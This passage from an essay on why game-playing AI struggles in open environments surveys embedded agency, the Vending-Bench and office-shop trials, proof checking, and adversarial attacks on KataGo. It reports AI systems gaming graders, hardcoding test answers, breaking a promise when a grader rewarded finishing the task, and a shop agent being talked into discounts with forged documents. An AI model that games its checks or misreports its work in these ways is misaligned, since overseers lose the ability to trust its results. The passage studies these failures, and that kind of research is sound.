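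AlphaZero ran on physical machines that someone could unplug, but nothing on the board represented those machines. By contrast, if an AI agent managing a company's servers shuts down programs to free memory, one of them may be the harness that keeps the agent running. Someone could also copy the agent or edit the notes it relies on.

Ordinary game theory deals awkwardly with copies of the same agent. Suppose two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Refusing earns more whatever the other agent does, so under standard game theory each should refuse. But if identical agents always choose alike, the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy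 will do.

An agent that can predict itself may also have trouble comparing its options. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it is certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, and calculating what would follow from taking it requires dividing zero by zero. An agent that relies on logical proofs can also choose wrongly. Suppose it takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more. If it does take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true in logic, because the agent doesn't take the $10. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that, with enough time, the agent will find a valid proof that the $5 pays more, and so will take it, even though this reasoning looks circular.

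The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, avoids these problems because it is separate from its environment. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so it is not in any of the environments it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations, and reports both positive and negative results.

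Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend this idea to agents that consider whole universes that include the agent itself. Such an agent can learn that others resemble it, and may cooperate with an identical copy because its own choice is evidence of the copy's. The learning results require the agent to give the true universe some probability from the start, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to meet when agents predict one another, because each prediction affects the behaviour it is meant to predict. Meulemans and colleagues prove that idealised agents can meet it if they can consult a "reflective oracle". This imaginary device answers questions about programs that use the same device, and randomises when any definite answer would contradict itself. The result shows that embedded agents can be consistent in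 principle, but no real machine could run the idealised version.

### What happens to the guarantees

Many of these criticisms support the argument that methods proven correct for games lose their guarantees in open environments. Planning requires a model of what can happen, and no model of an open environment is complete.

Brooks would reject the first step, since a robot can avoid obstacles without predicting anything far ahead. Game programs can also do without planning during play, as DeepNash did at Stratego. But DeepNash first had to play a very large number of simulated games, so it still needed a model for training. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) quotes the roboticist Chelsea Finn, who observed that the famous game results all came from settings that people could simulate perfectly. Finn said that a simulator gives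 a robot arm a useful start but misses details of touch that matter for screwing on a bottle cap.

The second step is true by definition, but the missing possibilities may matter a lot or very little. Engineers often reduce their effect by closing off part of the world. Railways have fences and signals, and some warehouses keep people away from the robots. A plan for such a place can work well for years even though its model leaves out nearly everything.

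An agent may never settle on an answer if the truth is not among the possibilities it considers. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 400 tosses, a lead of 20 heads would be quite ordinary, and the agent would then favour 60% by about 3,300 to one. If the tossing continues, tails will eventually lead by 20, and the agent will be just as confident in 40%. It can go back and forth forever, even though it follows the rules of probability correctly at every toss.

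Even if every hypothesis on its list is false, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule never predicts much worse than the best of them, as Demski and Garrabrant explain. If the agent gave that hypothesis a probability of π at the start, its total extra loss is at most log(1/π), however many predictions it makes. In the coin example, with equal starting probabilities, the limit is one bit, which is the loss from a single fifty-fifty guess. But the better of two false hypotheses may still predict poorly, and the guarantee doesn't cover the results of acting on the predictions.

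One reply is that the agent should have had a longer list of possibilities. Any uncertainty can be included in a large enough hidden state, just as the tiger agent can treat the accuracy of its hearing as one more hidden fact. The problem is then an ordinary POMDP. AIXI takes this to its limit by including every computable environment. In principle, then, openness is not a completely different kind of problem.

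In practice, AIXI is limited by computation and by the choice of starting probabilities. Planning with a handful of hidden states can already be very hard, and AIXI's list of possible environments is infinite. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so if the simplest accurate description of an environment takes 1,000 bits, AIXI may lose the equivalent of 1,000 fifty-fifty guesses before it predicts as well as that description. This would hardly matter to a program that can play millions of practice games, but it could be disastrous on a public road. The starting weights also depend on the programming language, because a description that is short in one language may be long in another. AIXI's list also leaves out any world that contains AIXI itself.

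A simpler fix is to add one more state called "something else". The list is then complete, but the agent can't update its beliefs properly, because it needs to know how likely each observation is in each state, and "something else" is too unspecific to determine those probabilities. People still act sensibly on such vague knowledge. A builder who expects some kind of trouble keeps money in reserve and avoids steps that are hard to undo, although no formula determines how much to set aside.

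The argument is therefore sound, but losing guarantees matters less than it seems to, because many of the strongest game programs, including AlphaZero, Obscuro and Pluribus, never had them. Researchers trusted these programs because they repeatedly won matches under fixed rules. Experiments are needed to find out how well such programs cope when something changes.

### Changing the rules without warning

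Game-playing agents used to cope badly with even minor changes to their environment. Luo and colleagues describe agents with superhuman scores that fail completely after such changes. In 2017, researchers at the company Vicarious trained an agent on the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. When they moved the paddle slightly higher, a change a person would barely have noticed, the agent could no longer play well.

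In 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA started the SAIL-ON programme to build agents that could handle such changes. The test environments included Monopoly, a copy of Angry Birds and a version of Minecraft. Partway through a series of games, the evaluators changed something without warning the agent or telling its developers what to expect. They then measured whether the agent detected the change and how much of its performance it recovered.

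One agent from the programme, HYDRA, planned with a written model of the game's physics. When events stopped matching its predictions, it searched for a small correction to the model, such as a different strength of gravity, that would explain them. This let it recover after far less play than a conventional learning agent needed. But its developers had to specify the kinds of correction it could try, so HYDRA could handle only the unexpected changes that one of those corrections could describe.

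Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, proposed a broader test using games whose rules or goals are hidden or change during play. They criticised existing tests for measuring mainly how well an agent ends up playing rather than how efficiently it learns how the game works.

The best language models now work out unfamiliar games efficiently, as their ARC-AGI-3 results show. They can also suggest a kind of explanation that no developer supplied, which HYDRA couldn't do. Their training text describes far more situations than any designer could program, so fewer things are entirely new to them. This is a strong objection to the view that AI will fail whenever it leaves a closed environment. However, ARC-AGI-3's rules never change during a game, so success there doesn't show that a model will notice when rules it relies on stop being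 true.

### A shop in a simulation and in an office

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has tried the same kind of business in both settings. Its simulation, Vending-Bench, gives a model $500 and a vending machine. The model finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly tripled its $500.

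That spring, Andon Labs and Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In about a month, the shop's value fell from around $1,000 to less than $800. How much simulated customers bought depended on price, season and weather. Real customers asked for tungsten cubes, which the model bought and then sold at a loss. They also talked it into giving discounts. For a while, the model told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

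This was a single real run, with different tools and stock from the simulation, so the gap between the two results only roughly measures the effect of openness. Some of the mistakes were also basic business errors. For example, the model did not act on an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought online for $15.

Much of the problem was fixable. In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer Claude models, better tools and a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business had expanded to New York and London, and few weeks still ended in a loss. Simulated results also improved, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a harder version of Vending-Bench.

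People still found things that nobody had prepared the agent for. During the second phase, an employee suggested a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent favored the idea until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The model had very probably read about this law in training, and it accepted the point when told. Its problem was closer to Hart's than to ignorance of the law, because it failed to consider the possibility when it mattered. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar shop that year, they persuaded it to give away its stock, partly by showing it forged company documents, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Andon Labs could add onion contracts and forged documents to its simulation only after real customers had thought of them.

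## Goals that can be checked and goals that cannot

The goal in chess is to win, and the rules determine whether a player has won. A shop's bank balance captures much of what its owner wants, but many other tasks have no comparable measure. Nobody can tell from a number whether a report was useful or a doctor's advice was kind.

Checkmate is a complete description of the goal, because nothing else that happens in the game affects the result. A player who wins with a single pawn left gets the same point as one who never lost a piece. Checking for it takes little computation, since a program only has to confirm that the king is under attack and that there are no legal moves. Checkmate is also exactly what a player wants, at least while they are trying to win, so they won't achieve it and then realize they meant something else.

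Most goals lack at least one of these features, so people use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity in place of what they want. Chess programs also use proxies, such as Shannon's 9 points for a queen. A program that only counted material would take a queen and overlook mate on the next move. In chess, though, such mistakes show up in the game's result, which is how AlphaZero's estimates improved.

### Hassabis's three conditions

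Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he listed three features of a problem that suits AI: a massive space of combinations, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator.

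Protein folding has a huge search space. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and a typical one could take an estimated 10³⁰⁰ shapes, compared with about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions in Go. Yet real proteins fold within milliseconds, so Hassabis infers that physics must guide them towards the right shape.

Predicting a protein's shape also has a clear objective. Laboratories can measure the shape, and a prediction is better the closer it comes to the measurement. A competition called CASP has tested programs this way every two years since 1994. To be useful to experimentalists, predictions needed an average error of less than one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. AlphaFold2 reached that accuracy in 2020.

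Protein folding differs from chess most in where the answers come from. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had collected over decades, and a single shape could take years to determine. AlphaZero could score a new game with very little computation, but no program could compute the true shape of a new protein to check AlphaFold's prediction. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and laboratories have measured the shapes of only a small fraction of them.

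Hassabis's conditions also don't require the objective to be what people ultimately want. A biologist may want to know a protein's shape to design a drug, but an accurate shape doesn't guarantee that the drug will work.

### Proof checkers

Mathematics comes closer to chess. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a mathematician writes both the statement and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and show that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*). The kernel accepts this proof but rejects one that gives the sum as 2*mn*.

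A proof assistant's kernel does the job of the rules of chess. The statements left to prove are like the position, each proof step is like a move, and the proof is finished when no statements are left. Unlike a chess player, a mathematician has infinitely many possible moves, because any intermediate statement can be introduced, and a long search that finds nothing doesn't show that no proof exists. But anyone can check a finished proof as mechanically as they can check a checkmate.

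A goal that can be checked allows a program to practise without a teacher. Silver and Sutton report in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

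In November 2026, the same kind of checking settled the best-known open problem in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis. Dating from 1859, it concerns a function whose zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the zeros, apart from one easily described set, lie on a single line. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Lean users certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog.

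They used four checks that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

1. The formal statement had to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore could not word it to suit the proof.
2. The code had to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file.
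3. The code had to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
4. The proof had to be valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check matters because a file that assumed the hypothesis as an extra axiom would also compile. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

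People can therefore trust a proof after reading only its statement and definitions, which are short, as long as they trust the checkers. The main remaining danger is an error in the statement, because a kernel can't check whether a definition matches what its author meant. For instance, Lean's library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, which is convenient for programmers but can give a carelessly written statement an unintended meaning.

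### Rebuilding software

Some programming tasks have an equally firm standard because a finished program already exists. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the released programs, work that used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes the success to automatic comparison with the original. In the strictest form, the new source code has to compile into exactly the same bytes as the original.

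Programmers can also check a translation of a program into another programming language. The bytes will differ, but they can give the old and new versions the same inputs and compare their behaviour. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described how one engineer, supervising Claude, translated the roughly 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another language in 11 days.

The comparison covers only the inputs someone tries, and a perfect copy also has the original's bugs. Matching every byte doesn't make the new source code easy to read either, and readable code is often the reason for the reconstruction.

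For programs that don't exist yet, researchers have to create the standard. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this by adapting self-play. One language model plays two roles. In the first, it explores a working program, inserts a bug and weakens the tests that would reveal it. In the second, it sees the removed tests and has to repair the program so that they pass.

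The bug-maker gets the highest reward for bugs that are hard but possible to fix. If the solver fixes a bug in some but not all of its attempts, the reward is 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The reward is about 0.78 for a bug fixed one time in eight and 0.1 for a bug fixed half the time. It is −0.8 for a bug that the solver always or never fixes, and −1 for an invalid bug. Training this way raised the model's scores by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks of real software problems, more than training on tasks written by people did.

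Wei and colleagues had to close several loopholes with precautions that the rules of chess don't need. They restore the original test files before grading, so that the solver can't pass by editing the tests. They delete the program's version history, where the solver could look up the correct code. With simple instructions, the bug-maker ended up making trivial one-line changes, so they told it to remove whole pieces of code or undo past improvements.

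### When the measure and the goal come apart

Mathematicians disagree about whether the purpose of mathematics is to produce checked proofs. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration appeared a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

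The signatories argue that a solution to a famous problem used to reliably mean that someone had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they fitted into a textbook. Students also trained by working on such problems. AI companies can now produce solutions without the rest of this process, and often announce them before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. The signatories fear that if companies keep solving problems as a benchmark, mathematicians will get more answers while the community that turns answers into understanding declines.

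The Riemann proof illustrates the distinction between goals that can be checked and goals that cannot. The Lean community certified it within a day, but KIberblick noted the day after that nobody had yet understood it. By November 25 there was a 76,000-line version, which Michael Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed. That version is still very long, but much more promising to study.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. He sees machine proofs as an addition to mathematicians' tools, and thinks people can decide which ones are worth understanding. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal but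 observes that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, so mathematicians were using this proxy for understanding before AI companies adopted it.

Both replies are compatible with the declaration's main point, that people can solve a problem without understanding it. The prediction of harm is harder to assess. A difficult proof can give mathematicians something to study, and AI may also help them simplify it, but there is no measure of understanding to show whether the gains outweigh the losses.

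In programming, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, there is more than twice as much coding activity per release as before. Some of the extra work may improve existing products, go into internal tools or lead to later releases. Still, a company that judged AI by the amount of code written would greatly overestimate how much more software reached its customers.

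Passing tests is also a proxy for good code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers, who decide whether to accept changes to a program, to review AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. METR reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after adjusting for their rejection of some human-written fixes. In an earlier study, METR had found that working AI-written code often lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was poorly written. The agents in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But a model can improve its benchmark score without fixing any of these problems, because the tests don't measure them.

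### Specification gaming and side effects

Researchers use the term *specification gaming* for when a system satisfies its objective as written, but in a way its designers didn't want. In a 2016 example, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used the points as the reward, assuming they would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It went round in circles hitting them, crashed into other boats and repeatedly caught fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

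The agent successfully learned to maximise the score it was given, and a better learner might have found the lagoon sooner. The designers could change the scoring after watching the boat, but this kind of repair requires someone to see the behaviour and recognise it as wrong.

An objective can also describe the task accurately but leave out everything else. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for each second it takes. A vase stands on the shortest path, and going round it takes two extra seconds. The objective includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the highest-scoring plan is to break it and save 2 points. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but that penalty would not protect a cat sleeping in the next room.

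A general penalty for changing anything would cover objects that nobody listed. But the robot has to change some things to do its job, and a strong penalty could make doing nothing the best plan. The designers would have to decide which changes matter, and they can't list them all in an open environment.

### What automatic grading may teach

Language models now do much of their learning on tasks that a program can grade. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three standard methods for improving a model after its initial training on text. One is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises tasks with checkable answers. Mathematics problems and programming tests suit this method well.

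If a grader has loopholes, models can learn to use them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a different weakness. One relied on a flawed measure of success, and another let the model evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the weakness without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports similar behaviour in current models, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program, though it calls the pattern still somewhat incoherent.

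An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a video-game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right and looking for the coin both earned full reward, and the agent learned to run right.

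A model that did whatever the grader rewards would earn full marks in almost any training. Højmark and colleagues call this behavior *reward-seeking*. In one of their examples, a model from late in training was asked for a random odd number, but apparently stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

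The team at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured the tendency by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The team then gave both copies programming tasks and subtracted the second copy's rate of using comprehensions from the first's. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

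| Type of model | Comprehensions when the grader likes them and users don't | Comprehensions when users like them and the grader doesn't | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Sides with users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Always prefers comprehensions | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The subtraction removes the effect of a model's own coding preferences. Making the grader's preferences conflict with users' preferences also distinguishes reward-seeking from the more innocent possibility that the model treats the grader's preferences as evidence of what users want.

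The team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents put users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law in conflict, the gaps stayed small throughout. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then faced a task that required it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

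The team also tried the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its graders. The model's average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version, so the method seems to detect what it is meant to.

The o3 results come from one training run of an old model, and they don't show how the released version behaved after safety training. The method also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several other motives centred on doing well in training are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

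Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 3, 2026) proposes a reason why such habits might spread. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

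Suppose a company has 10,000 practice tasks for training a model. If they are split evenly into 10 kinds, a trick that works for only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If they are split into 1,000 kinds, it has 10. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, can help with all 10,000 tasks in both cases, so variety gives it an advantage over the narrow tricks. In the simplified model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

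Pleasing the grader works across many tasks, but so do other useful habits. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example, and trying to understand what the user wants is another. Varied tasks alone therefore don't favour pleasing the grader over helping the user. The two habits earn different rewards only on tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, so the quality of the graders matters as much as the variety of the tasks.

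Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes that developers who can't remove every flaw from training should steer models towards a harmless form of reward-seeking, since flawed training might otherwise produce more dangerous motives. The proposal works only if developers can choose which motive a model learns, and the o3 run gives no evidence that they can.

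### Rewards from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI to learn much more from its own actions. In their 2025 essay, they concede that earlier game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to the real world, where there are many rewards and they seem ill-defined. Language models gained breadth by learning from human writing, but Silver and Sutton think this method limits them to what people already know. Human ratings impose a similar limit, because a rater who judges a plan before anyone tries it may reject a good idea.

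In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose *grounded rewards*, which are based on measurements of what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. The user would state a goal such as getting fitter, and a neural network would choose and combine the relevant measurements. The agent would pursue those measurements from day to day, and feedback from dissatisfied users would adjust the network over time.

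Grounded rewards would catch some errors that raters miss, such as recommending a diet that sounds sensible but makes the user tired. But every measurement on Silver and Sutton's list is still a proxy. Beta blockers, a type of heart medicine, lower a person's resting heart rate without making them fitter, and a tutor can raise exam results by teaching only what the exam covers. User feedback may correct such mistakes when the user notices them. However, it also rewards the agent for pleasing the user, so a flattering assistant may get better feedback than an honest one.

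Other researchers question whether a reward can express every goal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the assumption that it can as one of the dogmas. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, points out that goals arise and change with the environment, which makes it hard to identify the rewards behind real-world behaviour. This is a stronger objection to a fixed reward than to Silver and Sutton's adjustable one, but users would have to keep revising the adjustable reward as their aims changed.

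Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their method can't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want. They expect people to correct a bad reward step by step, and suggest that an agent told to make paperclips could have its reward changed at the first signs of human concern, before it used up the Earth's resources. This is plausible for gradual, reversible harms. It offers less protection when the first sign of trouble is an accident, or when the agent works unsupervised for months. Silver and Sutton also warn that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own.

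## Average strength and worst-case failure: the case of Go

Unlike a health assistant, a Go program has a goal that can be checked against the rules. Even so, the best Go programs had a weakness that let a beginner-level opponent beat them almost every time.

A system's *average performance* is how well it handles the opponents or inputs it normally meets, and its *worst-case performance* is how well it handles those that give it the most trouble. If a program wins 99% of its games against each of 1,000 opponents but loses every game to one other, its average win rate is 98.9% and its worst case is zero. Ratings and tournaments measure something close to the average.

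Exploitability, introduced earlier with the Coin Toss game, measures how far a strategy's worst case falls short of perfect play. If two Go players take each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees at least half the points. A program that loses 97% of such games to some opponent therefore falls at least 47 percentage points short. Go is too big to calculate a program's exact exploitability, so researchers instead train an opponent to beat the program. Any weakness this opponent exploits is real and gives a minimum for exploitability, but if it finds none, a better opponent still might.

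### Why Go should be the easy case

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to expect good worst-case play from Go programs. The programs are far better than people on average. An opponent can only place a stone or pass. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, a program that trains by self-play always faces an opponent that is trying to beat it. Go also has no built-in conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit, since the best strategy is also one that nobody can exploit. In contrast, making an image classifier harder to fool can make it less accurate on ordinary pictures.

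Theory supported the same conclusion, because idealised versions of self-play provably approach an equilibrium. The one hint of trouble came in 2016, when, as Hu and colleagues recall, AlphaGo made an error after an unexpected 78th move in its only loss to Lee Sedol.

### The ring attack

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins.

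In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play and searches much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network about any position but had no access to its internal parameters. An adversary that starts with random moves loses every game to a strong program, so the team began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

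The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind under the computer rules in use, then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of the time. The team then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary.

This adversary builds a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it. The adversary then slowly encircles KataGo's surrounding stones, which now form a ring with enemy stones inside and outside. KataGo doesn't detect that the ring is in danger. In one game the team analysed, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and began to close in at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most games, KataGo still put its chance of winning above 99%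 until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a fast home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

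The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. No single rating scale can represent these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games, without a computer's help, against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest on its server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other top programs the same way, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

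### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-picked ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against a May 2023 version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also attacked later versions of KataGo. One new adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits with a "gift attack", which didn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones in a position where it needed to capture one back, and the rule against repeating a position prevented the recapture. Wu added examples of this attack and of a new ring attack to KataGo's training. Another ring attack then beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even at 65,536 visits.

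The team's second defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Given enough search, the final version of KataGo almost always beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary from outside the arms race, which also used a ring, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. This adversary was trained with less than 5% of the compute spent on the defence. The arms race also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, and the original version beat the final one in 66% of games at equal search. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength in exchange for robustness.

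The third defence was a different kind of neural network. KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The team trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can compare distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of the top human players at 32,768 visits. A retrained ring attack beat it 78% of the time at twice as many visits.

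The table gives the main results from Tseng and colleagues. An adversary's compute includes that of any earlier adversary it was developed from.

| Version attacked | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
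| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
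| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The last percentage is so high because the transformer program had far less training than KataGo.)

The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and its progress had stalled. Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little compute. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. But the defender has to find the attacks before someone else does. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program.

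More search helps too. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But adversaries that trained against more search learned to set deeper traps. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move at a billion visits.

All these figures describe KataGo as it was in May 2024 or earlier, and current versions may be harder to beat.

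### Why the programs miss the ring

The ring itself seems to cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but barely affected the score, the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently.

Wu suggested that the convolutional network had learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. The transformer's losses show that convolution can't be the whole explanation, though the type of network may still matter. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolution with a transformer in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and tested the result in 720 games that began with a ring already on the board. The original adversary beat the combined network in 23.9% of games and a purely convolutional one in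 70.4%. That is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network. Training KataGo on hand-picked positions had also worked well until someone trained a new adversary against it.

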